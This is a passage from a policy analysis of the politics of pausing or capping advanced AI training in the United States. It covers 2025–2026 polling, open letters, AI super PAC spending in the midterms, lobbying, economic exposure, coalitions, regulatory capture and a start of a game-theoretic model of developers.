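Most Americans tell pollsters they would support a pause on advanced AI, which might encourage a president or Congress to impose one. But far fewer choose a ban when pollsters offer safety rules as an alternative, and few polls ask what people would give up for it. Scientists and AI company staff have signed several open letters about slowing AI, though most ask for something other than a pause.

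### Polls on a pause or a ban

In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about pausing work on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until the rules were stricter, an idea it attributed to some experts. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% favoured the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

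A year later, shortly before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25% opposed it.

These questions offered no specific alternative to a pause. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favours a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had them compare three policies in pairs (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The policies were no regulation, mandatory guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons and loss of control, and a temporary ban on building AI "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research showed it was safe.

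| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | Guardrails, 66% to 21% | 13% |

At most a third of the people who preferred a ban to no regulation still wanted one when they could have guardrails instead. Verasight's 67% therefore probably includes many people who want the government to do something about AI and would accept less than a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September 2026. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and far more wanted to slow it down.

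There is less evidence from other countries. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. In China, researchers asked students at elite universities about a six-month pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that the students were less supportive than respondents in American polls, though they are hardly typical of the Chinese public.

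### Differences between the parties

Pollsters without a position on AI policy more often ask whether AI is moving too fast. The share of Americans who think so barely changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June, then 63% among 1,559 adult citizens in late July. An AP-NORC poll in September found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

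The Hugging Face break-in had no visible effect on the total, even though YouGov's July poll began four days after OpenAI acknowledged it. The agreement between pollsters also makes their samples more credible, since Pew and AP-NORC recruit people at random while YouGov relies on volunteers.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 70% | 63% |
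| AIPI, June 2026 | Ban rather than no regulation | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Ban rather than guardrails | 26% | 19% | 18% |
| YouGov, May to June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 65% | 56% |

Democrats are more worried about AI, but most Republicans usually agree with them. The size of the gap is uncertain. Each party's share in the YouGov polls has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points, so some of the ten-point drop among Republicans from the first poll to the second may be due to chance. AP-NORC found a wider gap in September, with about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

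### How the wording changes the answers

In April 2023, YouGov tested whether arguments for and against a six-month pause affected support for it. They made little difference, with support at 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides. But the research group Rethink Priorities found only 51% support when it changed the question to say that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed a letter for the pause. Support is probably not very firm if it depends this much on who else supports the idea.

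Support can also depend on whether a question mentions a downside. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) describes a September 2025 survey of 1,700 registered voters in which 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. Yet it also cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to put AI safety first even if development slowed. The last two questions both mentioned slower development, so the 23-point difference may come mostly from asking about "safety" in one and "government oversight" in the other.

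Most voters seem to prefer a careful approach to AI even if it might let China take the lead, a risk that opponents of regulation often cite. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The margin was larger in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, where eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 chose careful development over moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

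The prospect of China leading in AI does persuade some people to favor faster development. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered that threat. The share who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%. The group reports the increase as "14%", presumably meaning 14 percentage points. It also found that 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to obey an international agreement limiting AI.

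None of these questions about China were about a pause, which would give up more of the American lead than stricter rules would. In the CBS survey, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Many of them also wanted AI to slow down, and they may not have considered how the two goals conflict. An international agreement would avoid the conflict if both countries obeyed it, but distrust of China makes it harder to win support for one.

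Medical benefits are a strong argument against stopping AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of about 1,300 adults in February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. Medicine was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists, and Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about it. Verasight's pause question did not mention medicine, so it did not measure how many supporters would accept a delay in new treatments.

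Worries about jobs, however, may lead people to support a pause. In June and July, 58% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to harm employment and 12% expected it to help. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). A compute cap might disappoint people who want a pause to protect their jobs, because companies could still use existing models to replace workers.

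### How much voters care

A voter can support a pause without caring enough about it to change their vote. Most of these surveys ask about AI on its own, so they cannot show how it ranks against prices, immigration or healthcare. CBS News (2025) offered a rough comparison in December, when it asked whether the Trump administration was focusing enough on various issues. It found that 73% said the administration was not focusing enough on lowering prices, while 45% said it was focusing too much on promoting AI development and 43% said its focus on AI was about right. That suggests much more agreement, and probably more urgency, about prices.

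AI may be becoming more important to voters. In AIPI's June poll, 74% expected it to become a bigger political issue. Many of them may have its economic effects in mind, since Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* finds that voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so these answers do not show which they would put first.

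Opinion is moving fastest on data centres, which affect people where they live. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, about four months apart. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. A politician could therefore gain more from opposing a local data centre than from supporting a national limit on training.

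Annenberg questioned most of the same people both times, which helps show how settled their views are. Answers about AI's overall impact on the country scored 0.64 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. That is reasonably steady, given that answers about how often people had used AI in the past month scored 0.66. Views on a pause may be less settled, because few people have had a reason to think about one.

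### What the open letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is the clearest request for a pause. It called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused in response, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

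Governments started to pay more attention. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Britain's Bletchley summit in late 2023. By May 2024, ten countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Neither agreement limited training. The letter may have contributed to the increased attention, though GPT-4 and ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue.

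The October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for a narrower but potentially much longer halt. Its text, published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not ask companies to stop training other AI.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the unusually varied signatories of a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. They include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it, and later reached 134,015.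 Eleven months after the statement, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in Congress. Their ban would be permanent, unlike the prohibition in the statement.

In July 2026, staff at the frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories want these tools to exist in case they become necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The 6abc headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is misleading, because someone who opposes slowing AI today could sign the letter.

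The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its publication and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, and Pachocki of OpenAI. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because they use staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees may not have seen the letter or may avoid signing public statements, so not signing doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed.

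Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. The signatories' comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague supported pacing but opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it was negligent not to have a plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for understating the danger.

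The most recent of these statements, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, is about a single company. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they clearly do not all want a pause. Anthropic delayed its next large training run less than two weeks later, but Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons, so it is hard to credit the statement with the delay.

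### Costs and particular laws

Neither polls nor letters show that people would accept the drawbacks of a pause. Poll respondents lose nothing by favouring one, and most signatories of the October 2025 statement do not work on frontier AI. A better survey would include specific drawbacks, such as a two-year delay in new medicines or a fall in the value of pension funds. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a suitable method, in which people chose between pairs of proposals with different features. The proposals varied in the purpose of the regulation, who developed it and whether it was national or international, but they did not include any drawbacks.

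The surveys also do not show agreement on a particular law. Few voters could say whether a cap should be 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, and pollsters have not usually asked. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes close by asking about a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, but nobody knows how large that is. The Data for Progress result is more relevant because it concerns an actual bill. But support for a pause and a ban on superintelligence does not imply support for the bill's prison terms or its ban on possessing some existing models.

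Experts disagree about the details too. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" but opposes a pause. Pachocki and Kaplan also signed it, but disagree about whether perplexity is a good basis for limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The paper suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and how to address them, and predicts that many of the answers would contradict each other. Without more agreement on those questions, governments would struggle to decide when to end a ban that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus".

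## Money, votes and offices: who can advance or block a limit

Public support alone rarely decides whether a limit becomes law, because most supporters never organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that people who would gain from a law benefit whether or not they helped to pass it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group is easier to organise if every member has a lot at stake, and one member may find it worthwhile to pay for the whole campaign.

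Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a compute cap would cost AI companies $100 billion in profit, a fifth of it at one company, and would be worth $1,000 in reduced risk to each of 260 million American adults. The public's total gain of $260 billion is much larger than the companies' loss. But the company would break even on a $50 million campaign if it lowered the chance of a cap by only a quarter of a percentage point:

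$50 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.25%

A citizen who gave $50 to the other side would need that donation to raise the chance by five percentage points, which is absurd.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays for them and who benefits.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Everyone | Entrepreneurial politics | A compute cap |
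| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | A dispute over one data centre |
| Everyone | A few | Client politics | A tax break for data centres |
| Everyone | Everyone | Majoritarian politics | A testing agency paid for by taxpayers |

A cap would impose visible losses on developers, chip makers, cloud companies and their investors. Places such as Loudoun County in Virginia, which gets much of its tax revenue from data centres, could lose too. If the cap prevented a catastrophe, nobody would see the benefit. Wilson thought such laws usually needed a determined politician or campaigner who could use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Opponents of a single data centre can win more easily, because the neighbours know it affects them and worry about their own electricity bills.

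The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that a rule often has two kinds of supporter. In his example, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, and the bootleggers had money. A compute cap has plenty of moral supporters, but few companies would clearly profit from it.

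### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

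Olson's theory predicts that most of the money would come from opponents of regulation, but Public First, which supports regulation, outspent Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. An independent tracker cited by Stan counted only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, probably because the larger totals include other costs and state races.

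This is weaker evidence against Olson than it looks, because Public First, like the other network, depends largely on wealthy people in technology rather than on millions of worried citizens. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First's network, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Amodei opposes a pause, so even the largest fund for AI regulation does not count as funding for a compute cap.

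| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina House primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
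| Montana House | Leading the Future's Republican arm, $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida governor | Leading the Future, over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won |

Sledge found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two fifths of it on the Bores race. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, so his defeat could have discouraged other politicians from regulating AI. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Defeating Bores also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

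Both networks then mostly stayed out of close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future could report that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running for safe seats. Its associates did take a risk on Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

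A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose the industry's super PACs. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Supporters of regulation see the results as a mandate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republicans by campaigning on unease about data centres. They also quote Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, who thought her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. But Democrats won almost everywhere, including in races where AI was barely an issue. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger over high prices and the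 Iran war, and to concern about corruption. Graham might have lost without any help from the AI industry.

The results suggest that money cannot make support for AI politically safe in an unfriendly year, but they are weaker evidence of what it buys after the election. Donalds backed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Other winners may be more willing to side with the funders, especially on technical provisions that few voters follow.

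AI companies and their investors could also spend far more. The crypto industry's super PAC spent $166 million in the same elections, and Elon Musk spent over $445 million on a much wider set of causes. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will continue in 2028.

### Lobbying and the advantage of blocking

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The company filings listed in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to $5.79 million, a gap Infobae attributes to different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

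These amounts are tiny for the companies. Meta plans $135 billion to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). At that rate, it would spend $5.9 million about every 22 minutes.

The totals also combine requests with different aims. Infobae reports that OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could make it easier for companies to slow down together. Money for an actual cap is scarce. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI went further, telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is too strong given what Public First spent.

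Companies that want to stop a law have an advantage that spending figures don't measure, because they need to block it at only one stage. A compute cap would have to get past a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president and the courts. If it had an 80% chance at each of these six stages, and the chances were independent, it would survive all of them about 26% of the time. Opponents can also offer to let a weaker bill through, which the cap's sponsors may prefer to nothing.

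The industry faces the same obstacle when it wants something from Congress. Opponents have repeatedly defeated a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, although the companies had much more money.

### How much the economy depends on AI investment

Politicians can see the risk of an economic downturn without AI companies threatening one. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The annual total is a little over 2% of American GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports, for example, that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end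 of 2025.

Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, as Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports from the government's first estimate. But much of this equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not count towards American output. Soto and colleagues added up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results:

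| Quarter | Contribution before imports | Effect of net imports | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 0.75 points | −0.61 points | 0.14 points |
| January to March 2026 | 1.18 points | −0.45 points | 0.73 points |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so AI accounted for about a third of growth. In the previous quarter, its net contribution was small. In the third quarter of 2026, AI imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). These estimates are rough because the categories include ordinary office computers and power lines unrelated to AI, and the method leaves out any gains from using AI at work.

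A collapse in chip purchases would reduce American output by much less than it reduced the companies' spending, because imports would fall too. Construction workers would be more exposed, since companies have to build data centres and power stations locally. Rainey reports that investment in data centres has squeezed out home building, so home builders and buyers might welcome a slowdown.

Share prices are probably a greater political obstacle. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten companies make up 39% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that nearly two thirds of retirement savers at the investment firm Fidelity keep everything in a single mixed fund. If those ten companies lost 30% of their value, the index would fall about 12% even if other shares held steady. Savers who also own bonds would lose less, but tens of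 millions of people could see a loss in their accounts.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week in November. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists the Democrats' victory and their promises of tougher AI regulation among the causes, along with higher interest rates and turmoil at Nvidia. Nobody can tell how much each contributed. NHPR also says Nvidia owns shares in AI companies and lends them money, which they use to buy its chips, so losses at one developer could spread quickly.

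Under a training cap, companies would still need their existing chips to run finished models for customers, and the cap could even free some chips for that purpose. But current share prices reflect an expectation that models will keep improving, so the first losses would come when investors revised that expectation, perhaps before Congress had passed anything. A government could reduce the shock by announcing a cap well above the largest existing training runs, as Aguirre and Miotti propose, though such a cap would also restrict training less at first.

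### The president and Congress

Trump's objections go beyond his belief that the danger is a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying that AI needs no control except a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies. That view lets him act against a particular company, as his administration did in June, but makes him unlikely to accept a permanent rule that would also bind him. Before the election, he threatened to veto everything from a Democratic Congress. He later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

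Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium outright in September because he thinks it would make America lose its lead over China. He said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Three Republican senators took different positions, though none proposed a compute cap. John Barrasso, who counts votes for the party leadership, saw no bill ready for a vote. Ted Cruz was seeking bipartisan agreement on a bill, and Josh Hawley wanted to make the government's informal testing mandatory.

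Democrats will control both chambers in January. Hakeem Jeffries, their nominee for Speaker, called in September for "decisive congressional action immediately", Scripps News reports. He could lose about 40 Democratic votes and still pass a bill. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, will join the House. But the party's plans for its first 100 days centre on the cost of living, and include early votes on health insurance and Medicaid, a health programme mainly for people on low incomes.

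AI regulation also divides Democrats. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, wants federal law to preserve American innovation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Both could vote for a testing bill, but a cap would force them to choose much more openly between safety and growth.

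Congressional investigations may matter sooner than legislation, because they need neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey told technology executives to expect many subpoenas. A committee that found evidence of a concealed accident could create the kind of scandal that Wilson thought such laws needed, and the committee would already control the hearings where the evidence came out.

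### The coalition for limits

The "Pro-Human AI Assembly", a September event in Washington, had both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon on its programme. The wider movement includes safety organisations, unions, religious leaders and opponents of data centres. Its breadth is useful because a cap would need votes from both parties, but its members want different things.

Safety organisations worry mainly about losing control of very capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international ban that could last for decades, while Public First accepts continued development under stronger safeguards. Safety organisations also disagree about Anthropic, which helps fund Public First but which the Center for AI Safety condemned in a November statement. A company that funds part of a movement can strengthen it while discouraging its most radical demands.

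Unions have more members and more experience of Washington than the safety groups. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws. A training cap would not directly address its usual concerns, which are layoffs, surveillance at work and bargaining rights. Construction unions often support new data centres because their members build them. They would find a compute cap that allowed construction to continue easier to accept than the Sanders moratorium.

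Residents who oppose a data centre may be satisfied if the developer moves it to another county. But they have shown that people will vote on AI when it affects them locally. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted in November to restrict data centres, while Landes cites a count of 33. Safety groups that adopted the residents' cause would gain supporters but might get laws about noise and water instead of limits on training.

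Religious leaders tend to object to AI replacing human judgement and relationships, as well as to the danger it poses. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, urged Trump in 2025 to be cautious about AI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Religious leaders can reach conservative voters who would distrust a Californian safety researcher.

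Left-wing and right-wing populists agree that a few companies have too much power, but Sanders wants workers to receive a share of the gains from AI, which many Republicans would reject. Many safety advocates also think a long pause needs a treaty with China. That would require right-wing populists to trust a government they see as an enemy, and Bannon is fiercely hostile to it.

These groups cooperate best when they want to stop something. All of them can oppose a ban on state AI laws, each for its own reasons, but a cap requires them to agree on its level, who enforces it and the conditions for ending it. Even the fairly modest FRONTIER Act lost the support of some safety advocates because of a provision overriding state laws.

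### Security agencies as a third party

National security officials support some restrictions on AI companies and oppose others. This group includes officials in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. They want the United States to have better AI than China, so they resist limits that bind only Americans. But they also want to keep the best models away from foreign spies and hackers, and they will restrict companies to do so.

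President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 already combined these aims by directing agencies to maintain the American lead in AI, use frontier models in their own work and help protect developers from foreign theft. The Trump administration has continued much of this approach with its chip controls and its arrangements for examining models before release.

Security officials have also acted faster than anyone else. The export control letter of June 2026 took two models off the market within hours, which no safety campaign has achieved. Yet the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began because the department wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude. An agency may decide to keep a model with a dangerous ability secret and use it, rather than conclude, as a safety campaigner would, that it should never be built.

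Security agencies are awkward allies for supporters of a cap. Agencies convinced that frontier models were too dangerous for private companies might move training into guarded government facilities instead of stopping it, and the public would then know less about it. Representative Lori Trahan wants the Commerce Department to supervise AI safety "out in the open", partly to avoid leaving it to the national security agencies.

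Inspections would also be difficult, because the strictest draft treaty would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Security agencies would dislike that but might accept it in some circumstances. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket factory in Utah and monitored its gates for years, while Americans did the same at a Soviet factory. American military leaders supported the treaty because it removed missiles that threatened their allies. They would probably need a similarly clear gain from China to support an AI cap.

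| | AI companies and investors | Coalition for limits | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Capital, lobbyists, technical staff and the threat of lost growth | Public sympathy, volunteers, unions and some wealthy donors | Secret information, legal powers and the trust of presidents |
| Where they can block | Congressional committees, the Senate's 60-vote rule, the White House and courts | Local permits, state legislatures and attempts to override state laws | Exports, government contracts, inspections and treaty negotiations |
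| Unity | Fairly united against a cap, divided over other regulation | United against industry privileges, divided over what to ban | Fairly united on China, divided over how openly to regulate |
| What they would probably accept | Audits, testing and one national standard | Anything from safety tests to a permanent ban | Chip controls, secret testing and a cap that reliably binds China |

Any two of these groups could probably pass or impose some measure together. Companies and security agencies could agree on secret testing, while the coalition and security agencies could agree on tighter chip controls. A lasting compute cap is harder because at least one group that could block it would have to give up something it values highly. Security agencies seem most likely to change position, since a serious theft or cyberattack would directly concern them.

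### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think that AI companies ask for regulation to shut out their rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen cast the heads of some AI companies as "bootleggers", Bruce Yandle's term for people who support regulation because they profit from it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a similar strategy. Trump, quoted by WLRN, asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

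Yandle's theory offers a plausible answer. A rule that costs every company $20 million a year would be a nuisance to Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. Established companies also know more than regulators, so they can influence technical standards to favour their own methods. Developers that publish their models' parameters would find it particularly hard to comply with a duty to shut a model down.

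An industry can profit from rules that address a real danger. In 1977, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported rules that in effect made new power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. The rules addressed real pollution, but they also protected dirtier coal from a competitor and made clean air more expensive. AI companies could likewise support a limit with a sound aim and still distort its details.

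Several existing rules are poorly suited to shutting out small rivals. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues, and the FRONTIER Act adjusts its requirements to a company's size. The companies affected already have lawyers and safety teams. Anthropic's draft bill, a weaker version of the FRONTIER Act, is a better example of self-interest. Andreessen's side also wants a single, light national standard, which would benefit its investments by sparing AI companies the cost of stricter state laws.

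A compute cap could protect the market leaders if they could keep selling models trained before it, because newcomers could not lawfully train with as much compute. The leaders would also save the billions they now spend on each new generation of models. But better algorithms would help newcomers catch up while the cap held the leaders back, and companies valued for their future growth would lose much of what justifies their share prices.

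Their behaviour also fits poorly with a plan to profit from a cap. Amodei, the executive critics accuse most often, opposes one, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against regulation. The charge of self-interest is therefore weak for a ban on large training runs, but credible for audits, licences and federal standards, where companies have proposed terms that suit them. Even where the charge is true, it does not show that the rule is bad, but it gives legislators a reason to ask small developers and independent researchers about the wording.

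### When powerful industries have lost

Concentrated industries do lose such fights, sometimes suddenly. In 1962, American drug companies persuaded senators to weaken a bill by Estes Kefauver to tighten drug regulation. That July, the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and that one sceptical federal official had kept it off the American market. Within three months, Congress restored much of the bill and unanimously passed it, requiring companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it.

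Car makers lost in a similar way four years later. General Motors, then the largest American company, had hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of its cars. Its president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966, and by September the United States had its first general law on federal safety standards for cars. Nobody in either chamber had voted against the original bills. Nader was the kind of campaigner Wilson had in mind, and the company's misconduct gave him the scandal.

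These examples are limited because the industries lost in both, and most of the bills that companies quietly killed have been forgotten. The drug and car scandals also had identifiable victims, while no comparable group has suffered from an AI model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that few voters had heard of.

Both laws also left the industries free to grow. Drug companies could develop as many medicines as they liked if they satisfied the regulator, and car makers had to change their designs but didn't have to sell fewer cars. The nearest equivalent for AI is a licence that depends on evidence of safety. Companies would fight a licence less hard than a cap, and legislators could vote for it without ordering anyone to stop training.

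## Why companies and countries wait for one another

A developer that would welcome a slowdown may keep training because it expects its rivals to do so. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when such expectations keep all developers training and what could change that.

### A game with two developers

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pause frontier training for a year. If no catastrophe follows, A values a clear lead at 100, staying level with B at 60 and falling behind at 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its chance is zero if both pause, 10% if one continues and 20% if both do. These figures are only illustrative. A's expected payoff is the value of its position times the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

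- Only A continues: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Both pause: 60 × 1 = 60
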